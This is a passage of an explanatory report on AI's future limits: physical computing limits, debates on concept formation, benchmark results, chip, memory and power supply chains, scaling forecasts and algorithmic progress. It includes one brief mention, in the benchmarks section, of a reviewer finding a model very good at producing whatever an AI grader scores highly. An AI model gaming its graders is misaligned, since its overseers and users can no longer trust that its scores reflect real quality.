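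LeCun also gives a reason to doubt that children learn from little data. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he calculates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 100 terabytes of visual data, based on about 16,000 waking hours and an optic nerve that carries about 2 megabytes a second. The text used to train a large language model, at three bytes a token, comes to nearly as much. (Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of his that is ten times higher.) If this is the right way to count, a teenager who learns to drive in an afternoon is also drawing on sixteen years of visual experience.

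But this sum counts the bytes a child sees, and Zheng and Meister's objection that people retain almost none of them still applies. People born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still grow up to reason well about objects and causes, though touch may make up for some of it. Vision therefore seems unlikely to account for the brain's lead in learning from few examples.

### The physical limits of computers

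Physics limits computers as well as brains. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) considers how densely matter can store and process information, how fast a component can switch, how long signals take to cross the machine, and how the machine gets energy and sheds heat.

Storage and switching could still improve greatly. Sandberg cites an estimate that molecular memory could use about 10 atoms per bit, or 5 × 10^21 bits in a cubic centimetre. That is enough to hold the brain's 50 terabytes more than ten million times over. Molecular parts could switch about 10^15 times a second before the energy involved started to break their chemical bonds, compared with a few billion times a second for today's transistors.

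Chips could also become much more energy-efficient. At its rated speed, a B200 uses about 4 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, roughly 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Each FLOP involves many bits, so the real scope for improvement is smaller. If each FLOP erases a thousand bits, chips could still become over 100,000 times more efficient before reaching that minimum. Sandberg notes that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use even less energy, though correcting errors would always use some.

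The speed of light becomes a limit sooner. In Cochrane and colleagues' model, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain, and light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time. A computer could therefore be as wide as India and have no more internal delay than a brain. But if it thought 10,000 times as fast as a brain, it would do 10,000 times as much thinking during each delay. To be as well coordinated as a brain, it would then have to fit within 300 metres, about the size of a large data centre. Packing the parts more tightly shortens the delays but makes the heat harder to remove. A similar trade-off limits the brain, though at a far lower level of performance.

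Some limits come from outside the computer itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that the physical world runs in real time. If a machine can't simulate an organism or an economy precisely enough, it has to run a real experiment and wait for the result. Building things takes time and materials, measurements are never exact, and some mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer.

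The physical limits on machines are far above those of the human brain, which helps Rees's argument over the very long run, but progress can stall well before reaching them. Processor clock speeds rose more than a thousandfold between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s, but have stayed at a few gigahertz since, far below the limits of molecular switching, because faster chips ran too hot. Chip makers put more processors side by side instead, which helps only with work that software can split up.

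Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts what large groups of AI systems can do together. They expect the level it reaches to depend on diminishing returns to research and on how far effective compute can grow.

### Can machines form new concepts?

A machine might have all the hardware it needs and still be unable to produce any fundamentally new ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier". One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. Today's models learn from human writing, in which people have already made that connection. If he is right, models could become very fast and learn from a vast amount of text without getting beyond the ideas people have given them.

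Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That sounds right, but no person of that time could have done it either. It took people centuries of work with telescopes, clocks and magnets. A fair test would give a large community of such models the same instruments and plenty of time.

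*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) draws on Kant to argue that a new concept not only compresses known patterns but also makes possible thoughts that nobody could have had before. Without the concept of force, for example, a student of motion has a long list of separate observations and no way to ask what they have in common.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes a related argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He divides reasoning into induction, which finds patterns in data; deduction, which works out what follows from premises; and abduction, which comes up with the premises. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), he argues that large language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. His main example is a physicist who imagined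 a bodily sensation and arrived at a new axiom. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) reports that Zahavy therefore wants to give models interactive simulated worlds to act in.

The weak point in the argument is the claim that inventing new concepts requires a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) cites Max Planck, whose leap to a new physics involved no bodily experience. It also describes an exception allowed by another critic, Farmer, who accepts that someone can see from a diagram that two separately developed theories are the same. The paper also sets out the view that a language model may not need its own body, since it can work with symbols that people have already connected to the world. That reply works better for recombining old concepts than for inventing new ones, which is the ability in dispute.

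Games provide better evidence against the barrier. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how researchers searched it for chess concepts that human players did not have, and taught some of them to four top grandmasters. This is strong evidence against the claim that computation can never produce a new concept. It is weaker evidence against the claim about language models, because AlphaZero could act in a world with exact rules and a clear result at the end of every game, conditions that physics and business don't offer.

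There is also some direct evidence that models and people use different concepts. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and models gave for their correct answers to puzzles in which the solver must work out how one grid is changed into another. People tended to describe objects, while models more often described individual cells, rows and columns. About 19% of the human rules were unusable, and the models are now at least a year old, so the size of the difference today is unknown. Still, the study shows that a model can get the right answer without using the concept the puzzle's designer intended.

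LeCun objects to language models in particular. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He wants "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world and what an action will change. His company, AMI Labs, builds them, so he has a stake in their success. He accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but says most of the real world is much harder to predict.

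LeCun may well be right that text alone isn't enough, but developers no longer rely on it alone. Genewein and colleagues note that current models also learn by trial and error in simulated tasks, use tools and spend extra computation on reasoning, and that better versions of the paradigm could include world models too. LeCun's stronger claim, that these systems retrieve answers rather than invent new solutions, looks out of date in mathematics, where Genewein and colleagues list several recent AI results, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In Zahavy's terms, such proofs could still be deduction from human premises, so they are stronger evidence against LeCun's claim than against Zahavy's.

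### What the latest tests measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by the time people need for the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails on half of the tasks that take people eight hours, though it may finish such a task in minutes.

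*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon therefore grows tenfold each year, the same rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute. If the match is more than a coincidence, slower growth in compute would soon slow the growth of the horizon.

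At that rate the horizon would pass a full working year in under two years. But the measurements become less certain as the tasks get longer. Few experts will spend months on a timed test, and the human times for some long tasks in METR's new set are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The tasks also need answers that are easy to score, which much real work lacks. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work that depends on judgement.

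In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks these problems are serious enough to make the trend misleading. He finds much shorter horizons on real research tasks in data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. His data include little or nothing from Anthropic, which has published less. They may also partly reflect habit, because an engineer who likes to check work every hour will assign hour-long tasks even if the model could handle longer ones. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can replace someone for a week.

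ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle worlds. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that Astra got the higher score with a special harness unavailable to rival developers and the lower one with the neutral harness.

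The lower score is the fair one for comparing models. The higher score also counts when judging what a machine can do, since people also do better with a notepad. With the special harness, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers. This makes it hard to argue that AI can't learn anything new quickly. The foundation itself says the result doesn't prove general intelligence, because the puzzle worlds are closed and always respond to an action in the same way. Real situations are open-ended and involve a lot of chance.

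FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI now reports 98% for Astra, which is all but one of the only 43 problems in the corrected set. Very few mathematicians could solve even a handful outside their own speciality. But someone had to know each answer to set the problem, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model could find mathematics that nobody knows. Open problems test that better, and OpenAI says Astra has already helped to solve some.

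These abilities don't all improve together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Astra leads with 166. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The index ranks models, but nobody knows how much real ability a point represents, so it doesn't show how many times better a model is than a person.

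The unevenness is clearer in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Astra's successor, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but it fits METR's finding on judgement and Epoch AI's failure to find a model that met its standard for an employee. AI has already passed nearly everyone on mathematics with checkable answers, but even a model that can do research-level mathematics understands an unclear request less well than a capable office assistant does.

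## How much do chips, memory and electricity limit AI?

More capable AI has so far needed more compute, and companies have to wait for a long supply chain to deliver it. One factory prints processors on silicon. Another mounts each processor beside its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. A third assembles these packages into servers, which then need a building and electricity. Each server needs both processors and memory, so a company with all the processors it wants but only half the memory can finish only half of its servers.

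| Step | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | 3–5 years for a new factory | Short |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel | 1–2 years | Still short in July |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2–3 years for a new factory | Very short |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and others | Months | Depends on parts |
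| Buildings | Cloud companies and developers | About 2 years for a gigawatt site | Depends on power |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, turbine makers | 3–5 years for new power plants, sometimes longer | Varies greatly by place |

### Processors and packaging

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design AI processors but pay TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to make them. A market analyst in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) says every leading AI chip goes through TSMC's factories. The main exceptions are Chinese chips such as Huawei's, because export controls prevent their designers from using TSMC.

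A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted by SemiWiki. A new manufacturing process takes five to seven years from the start of development to mass production, Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The processors on sale in 2027 will therefore come mostly from fabs that TSMC decided to build by about 2024, before it knew how large the demand from AI would be.

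TSMC is now expanding as fast as it can. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 20 plants under construction, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of its October results call. It expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, in 2027. For the previous generation, it plans to start production at new fabs in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027, and at two more in Taiwan and Japan in 2028. Until then, it is converting older equipment and moving work between production lines. It is also discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the fab.

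The machines inside the fabs could also run short. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but in October its finance chief said equipment supply was tight. He added that TSMC had arranged its purchases well in advance.

New manufacturing processes don't improve chips' efficiency as much as they used to. TSMC expects chips made with its next process, A14, to use 25% to 30% less power than 2-nanometre chips running at the same speed. A14 should arrive in 2028, about three years after the 2-nanometre process, so computation per watt would rise by only 10% to 13% a year. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips have improved by 40% a year on the same measure. Most of that improvement must therefore come from better chip design and less precise arithmetic, such as 8-bit numbers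 in place of 16-bit ones.

After fabrication, chips must be packaged. A processor and its memory need thousands of connections, more than an ordinary circuit board can hold, so TSMC mounts them side by side on a base with much finer wiring. Its largest packages in mass production are five times the area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and it is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area. Larger packages can hold more silicon and memory, but each one also uses more of the packaging plant's capacity.

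Packaging is cheaper to expand than fabrication. TSMC spends only 10% to 20% of its investment budget on packaging, testing and a few smaller items combined. But packaging capacity was still short in July, according to a summary of TSMC's earnings call in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). TSMC welcomed new rival packagers because their extra capacity would help it sell more processors.

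Servers and buildings are less of a constraint. Assembly firms can add production lines in months, though they depend on many smaller parts. An analyst on TSMC's October call mentioned tight supplies of the lasers that link servers by optical fibre. AI agents are also raising demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that sit beside the AI chips, because agents need CPUs to run programs and search through files. Companies can finish even a gigawatt-scale data centre faster than TSMC can build and equip a fab, if they can get the power.

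### Memory

A processor can't work on data that hasn't arrived. HBM speeds up delivery by stacking eight, twelve or more memory chips and connecting the stack to the processor through a very large number of parallel wires. The chips are a form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer and phone. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM and most of its other DRAM, so every stack of HBM takes up factory space they could have used to make memory for laptops.

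HBM also takes up more factory capacity. Micron told investors in 2024 that a bit of HBM needs about three times as much as a bit of ordinary DRAM. One reason is that the tiny vertical wires connecting the layers, and the extra circuits around them, take up silicon that could have stored data. Another is that stacking wastes good chips, because one bad layer or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers goes on successfully 98% of the time, only 78% of the stacks will work. If HBM also needs 2.3 times as much silicon per bit before any losses, the factory uses 2.3 ÷ 0.78, or about three times, as much silicon for each working bit.

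If each bit of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three times as much factory capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, HBM can cause a shortage without being a large part of the market. If a tenth of all DRAM bits were HBM, they would take up a quarter of the factory capacity.

DRAM prices rose sharply in 2026. Between the second and third quarters, SK hynix's average DRAM price went up by a percentage in the high 20s, while its shipments grew only about 10%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The company's third-quarter revenue was 104.6 trillion won, more than four times the 24.4 trillion of a year earlier. Total DRAM supply is growing by a percentage in the mid-20s this year. If SK hynix's shipments grew at a similar rate, its average price more than tripled. The company kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit, an extraordinary margin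 for a manufacturer.

Ordinary DRAM may even have become more profitable than HBM. SK hynix said that HBM prices would rise next year, narrowing the price gap with ordinary DRAM, which implies that HBM is now behind, at least on the measure the company had in mind. This is probably because customers agree on HBM prices about a year ahead, while ordinary DRAM prices change much more often. If so, AI companies have had some protection from this year's price increases and will lose part of it in 2027.

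In its third-quarter results, published on 27 October, SK hynix (2026) says it expects "the structure in which demand exceeds supply to persist through 2030". It attributes this to the technical difficulty of the newest processes and the long time it takes to build a factory. On the call that followed, the company added that more factories do not necessarily mean more supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Advanced products such as HBM take more steps to make, and each new generation of smaller memory cells adds fewer bits than the last.

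Construction can be slow. SK hynix chose a site at Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2019, but problems with permits, land and water kept it from starting work on the first fab until 2025. It expects full-scale operation there next year. Its other new plant, M15X, went much faster. The company plans to have it at maximum capacity by the end of 2026, less than three years after deciding to build it.

A shortage forecast from a company that sells the scarce product calls for some caution, since customers who believe it will hurry to sign contracts. SK hynix has also pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage by three years in the space of one year. In October 2025 it expected supply to stay tight only through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025).

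The contracts are better evidence than the forecast. Fourteen large customers have signed long-term agreements, typically for five years, that cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028. They include deposits and keep prices within an agreed range. SK hynix also says its DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes orders customers are still negotiating. Those orders could shrink if AI companies run into trouble, and the memory industry has a long history of overbuilding in good years and then losing money.

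Reports of enormous demand may overstate how much memory customers will buy. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent with SK hynix for more than twice the world's capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured in silicon wafers, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). But a letter of intent isn't an order. SK hynix now says its customers want more than double what it can supply, although buyers in a shortage often ask several suppliers for more than they need.

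A shortage of memory doesn't reduce the number of AI processors one for one, because processors can be built with less memory, though some will work less well. SK hynix confirmed that some customers are switching from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones, and press reports name Nvidia as one of them. The same number of memory chips then makes 50% more stacks, enough for 50% more processors. Each processor would lose a third of its memory if nothing else changed, but the next generation of memory chips will hold more. If each layer goes from 3 gigabytes to 4, an eight-layer stack will hold 32 gigabytes, compared with 36 for the old twelve-layer one.

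### Electricity

Running an AI chip takes much more power than the chip itself draws. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, draws up to 700 watts, and that the rest of the server, the network and the cooling raise the peak to 1,700 watts per chip. A gigawatt can therefore run about 590,000 H100s.

The United States as a whole has plenty of electricity by comparison. It generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, while all its data centres used about 20 in 2024, mostly for purposes other than AI. *Scaling Intelligence*, a 2025 white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, finds it plausible that AI data centres will have more than 100 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2030. It assumes that half of this would be in the United States, where it would equal close to 5% of the country's generating capacity. The United States had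 about 5 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity when the paper came out. *AI in 2030* puts AI's share of global electricity demand at 1.2% in one passage and at over 2% in another.

AI companies can also afford the electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a chip that needs 1.7 kilowatts uses 17 cents of electricity an hour, while renting the chip costs about $2 an hour. If the price of electricity doubled, the total cost would rise by less than 10%, so a company would much rather pay double than leave its chips idle.

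The main difficulty with electricity is getting a gigawatt to one place quickly. Aluminium smelters, until recently among the largest single users of electricity, need about a gigawatt at most, while AI companies are planning sites that would need up to 5. That is about the combined peak capacity of the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the biggest cluster in the United States. Only about 27 American power plants produce more than 2.5 gigawatts, and most have already sold much of their output under long contracts. When Amazon arranged to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of the cost of the grid and tried to limit it to 300 megawatts.

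Companies that build their own gas plants can avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they must wait for turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and they now have enough orders to keep them busy until near the end of the decade. In 2024 Epoch AI thought that a company could arrange a large new supply of gas or solar power within three to five years. For gas, five years now looks more realistic than three. Small turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries arrive sooner, usually at a higher price, which AI companies can afford for the reason above.

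Many of the applications that grid operators receive are for data centres that nobody will build. In Great Britain, requests to connect large users of electricity rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. The whole country's peak demand is about 45 gigawatts. A developer can apply at several sites for a single project, and can often join the queue before it has land, customers or money. Developers also ask for the most power they might ever need, but data centres use only about half of their rated capacity on average. If every project had applied at three sites and would use half of what it asked for, the 125 gigawatts of requests would amount to about 21 gigawatts of actual use.

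Even the imaginary projects delay real ones, because engineers have to study each request in turn. Texas, one of the most popular states for new data centres, has paused approvals for new connections. Sites that already have approval can go ahead, so a short pause would do little harm. A long one would begin to reduce computing capacity about two years later, when the blocked data centres would have opened, unless their developers found power in other states.

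Chipmakers say that power is not currently holding AI back. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's management told analysts in January that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years ahead and that the main bottleneck was TSMC's own wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts chips. TSMC has since sent its own teams to inspect American data centres, and Wei reported in October that construction and power supply were in good shape, according to 张. SK hynix expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027 and their investment to grow by over 60%.

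Both companies want investors to believe that customers can use everything they sell. But they would also lose a lot of money if they built fabs for chips that customers didn't have the electricity to run, so they have good reason to check. Their evidence comes mainly from the largest cloud companies, which can plan years ahead and choose among many regions. A smaller developer with one site in a crowded part of the grid may well run short of power before it runs short of chips.

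### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
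| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100s or their equivalent | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computer | (Not a matter of supply) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030 if someone was willing to pay for it. Growth beyond that would be limited first by the supply of electricity, then by the supply of chips.

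Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x more efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to give another 2x, and runs to last 3x longer, which spreads the work over more time. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or about 6 gigawatts.

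The study expected American data centres to grow from 40 gigawatts to about 90, with 60 of the 90 going to uses other than AI. The company with the largest share of the remaining 30 might have a third of it and could put 80% of that into one training run, which gives about 8 gigawatts. The run would need 6, so the margin is small, and both figures are rough. If demand for ordinary computing grew 11% a year instead of the expected 8%, or if the largest company had a fifth of the AI capacity instead of a third, there would not be enough power for the run.

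Two later estimates are broadly similar. *Scaling Intelligence* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The top of the range is so high partly because, according to the paper, runs probably won't keep getting longer. Methods improve so quickly that a model trained for a year may be out of date by the time it is finished. If the runs in the 2024 calculation lasted no longer than Llama's, they would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6. The paper did not study the bottlenecks in detail, so it leaves open whether anyone could supply that much power.

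*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. If Grok 4 was the largest in 2025, that means about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, somewhat more than the 2024 study's estimate of what was feasible. Epoch AI also expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow only 2.3x a year, about half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Training can outpace supply for a while because one of those runs used only about 2.5% of the installed total while it was under way. But if training compute grows 4.5x a year and runs get no longer, that share nearly doubles each year and passes a third after four years. Growth in training compute would then have to slow to the growth rate of the total supply.

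It is too early to say whether the 2024 forecast was right. Training runs growing 4x a year from GPT-4, released in March 2023, would have reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, almost exactly the size of Grok 4's run. The same trend gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by now, but no company has reported a run of that size. One may exist, since most companies keep such figures secret. Companies may also be using their extra compute for experiments and customers instead of larger runs. If Grok 4's run is still the largest, the biggest runs would have to grow a little over 4x a year from now until the end of 2030 to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

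Memory and processors now appear to limit AI more tightly than power does. This is consistent with the study, which found that packaging and HBM were already holding back chip production in 2024 and projects that power will be the tightest limit in 2030. By then TSMC's and SK hynix's new fabs will be open, and the wait for turbines may still be long.

### Who has paid for the shortages?

Total AI computing power has so far grown at least as fast as expected, which suggests that the shortages haven't slowed AI much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year. When sales grow at a steady rate, the installed stock eventually grows at the same rate, which here is slightly faster than the 2.3x a year in *AI in 2030*. Installed computing power might have grown even faster with more memory, but nobody can say by how much, because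 what customers wanted is a poor guide to what they would have bought.

AI companies kept growing at that pace partly by outbidding other buyers, so people who want a new phone pay part of the cost of the AI boom even if they have no interest in AI. SK hynix expects shipments of PCs and smartphones to fall next year because memory is expensive and scarce, according to 조 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망*. TSMC says that higher component prices are hurting consumer products, and it is planning cautiously for those markets in 2027. Its sales of chips for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, grew 22% in the third quarter alone and now make up 68% of revenue, compared with 21% for smartphones.

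The same price rises also make AI companies' servers more expensive, so each dollar buys fewer FLOP than it otherwise would. This works against the long-run improvement in FLOP per dollar of about 1.5x a year.

AI chip buyers can't keep outbidding TSMC's other customers forever. High-performance computing already accounts for 68% of TSMC's revenue, so replacing all the company's other business would increase it by only 47%. After that, it could grow no faster than TSMC. TSMC expects its revenue to rise about 44% in 2026. If spending on AI chips grew at that rate, and each dollar bought 1.49x as much compute as the year before, total AI compute would grow about 2.1x a year, which is slower than 2.5x but still very fast. This estimate is rough because TSMC's revenue depends on prices as well as output, and the high-performance category includes non-AI chips.

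Memory leaves AI less room to grow. SK hynix expects the industry's DRAM supply to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027. If AI data centres take 40% of all DRAM and want 60% more next year, in line with the growth in cloud companies' investment, their extra demand would equal 24% of this year's output and use up practically all the new supply. Everyone else would get the same amount as before, even if they wanted more. AI would then have just over half of the total, and another 60% increase would have to come largely from the supply for phones, laptops and cars.

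### Compute lost to waiting

AI companies also don't use much of the compute they already have. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 15% to 35% of their rated speed in most training, which would mean that 65% to 85% of the possible arithmetic never happens. Broken equipment and poor software cause some of this loss, but much of it happens while chips wait for data.

The delay from reading memory is easiest to see when a chip runs a finished model. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the numbers that make up the model. A model of 70 billion numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading the whole model takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about two operations for each number, takes only 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed. If the chip serves one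 customer, it spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

The usual remedy is to serve many customers at once. The chip reads each of the model's numbers once and uses it for all of them, so with 100 customers it does 6.2 milliseconds of arithmetic in each 17.5-millisecond pass, or about a third of the time. But the chip also has to store and read a separate record of each customer's conversation. The model takes up 140 of the B200's roughly 190 gigabytes, which leaves about 50 for those records. Long conversations fill that space quickly, so the chip can serve fewer customers at once. A smaller stack of HBM can therefore reduce how much work a processor does even though its rated speed stays the same.

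In training, the links between chips cause much of the waiting. A large run spreads its data over thousands of chips, which have to combine their results before the next step can start, so one slow chip or crowded cable delays them all. When the model is too big for one chip, as it often is, the chips also have to exchange partial results during each step. Faster links reduce the waiting, which is one reason the supply of lasers and networking chips matters.

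More chips can't shorten a training step beyond a certain point. Each batch of data has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again, and signals take time to travel at every stage. Companies use larger batches so that they need fewer steps, but past a certain size the extra data improves the model little. If a run needs 10 million steps and each takes at least a second, it will last at least 116 days, however many chips it uses. Epoch AI calls this limit the "latency wall" and estimates that, with 2024 equipment, it would cap runs at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. That is 15 to 500 times larger than the run it thought feasible by 2030, so the limit is unlikely to matter this decade.

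In the near term, companies have more to gain from reducing the everyday delays. A developer that raised its chips from 25% to 35% of their rated speed would get as much extra computation as from buying 40% more chips, without waiting for a new fab.

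## How far can better software make up for scarce hardware and data?

Software can stretch a limited supply of chips in two ways. Better code, scheduling and number formats let each chip do more operations a second, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so the gains from using it more fully must run out. Nobody knows how few operations a good model needs, so the limit on gains from better algorithms is unknown.

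### Getting more work out of each chip

If chips reach 15% to 35% of their rated speed in training, as Denain and Wu assume, perfect code would make them three to seven times faster. Real code will gain less, because chips will always spend some time waiting. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about kernels, the small programs that carry out the arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that is 50% efficient can at most double its speed.

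FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, reduces the time a processor spends waiting for memory. When a language model reads a passage, it compares each token with the others, which for 10,000 tokens produces a table of up to 100 million scores. Older code wrote the table to the chip's main memory and then read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks, keeping each block in a tiny, much faster memory on the processor until the block is finished. It produces the same result with roughly the same amount of arithmetic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore lists it among the advances that save time and energy without changing the FLOP count.

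Developers can also use less precise numbers. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so developers usually give each small block of 4-bit numbers its own scale. Shorter numbers need simpler circuits and take less time to move. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), each halving of the number of bits gives two to four times as much arithmetic for the same energy. That estimate relies heavily on manufacturers' ratings, so the gain in a working data centre may be smaller.

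Lower precision also helps with the memory shortage. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model of 70 billion numbers from 140 gigabytes to 35, so an Nvidia B200 can read it in a quarter of the time and has about three times as much room for customers' conversations. The model may lose some accuracy, and the bits can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

### Is it 3x a year or 60x?

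Better algorithms reduce the amount of arithmetic needed. An ordinary language model uses all of its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate from other studies that this halves the compute needed for a given result. The chips still have to hold all the experts in memory, so the method helps more with a shortage of processors than with a shortage of HBM.

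Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that such improvements together cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, a 1.7x improvement a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of compute from that of newer methods. They found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8x improvement a year.

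Newer estimates are mostly higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the published range as 3x to 60x a year. Over three years, those rates compound to 27x and 216,000x.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the results of many tests on one scale, which lets it compare models that never took the same test. Genewein and colleagues give its estimate as about 6x a year. The figure of 60x comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That paper draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that got the most ability out of their training compute, and its slope implies 16x to 60x a year.

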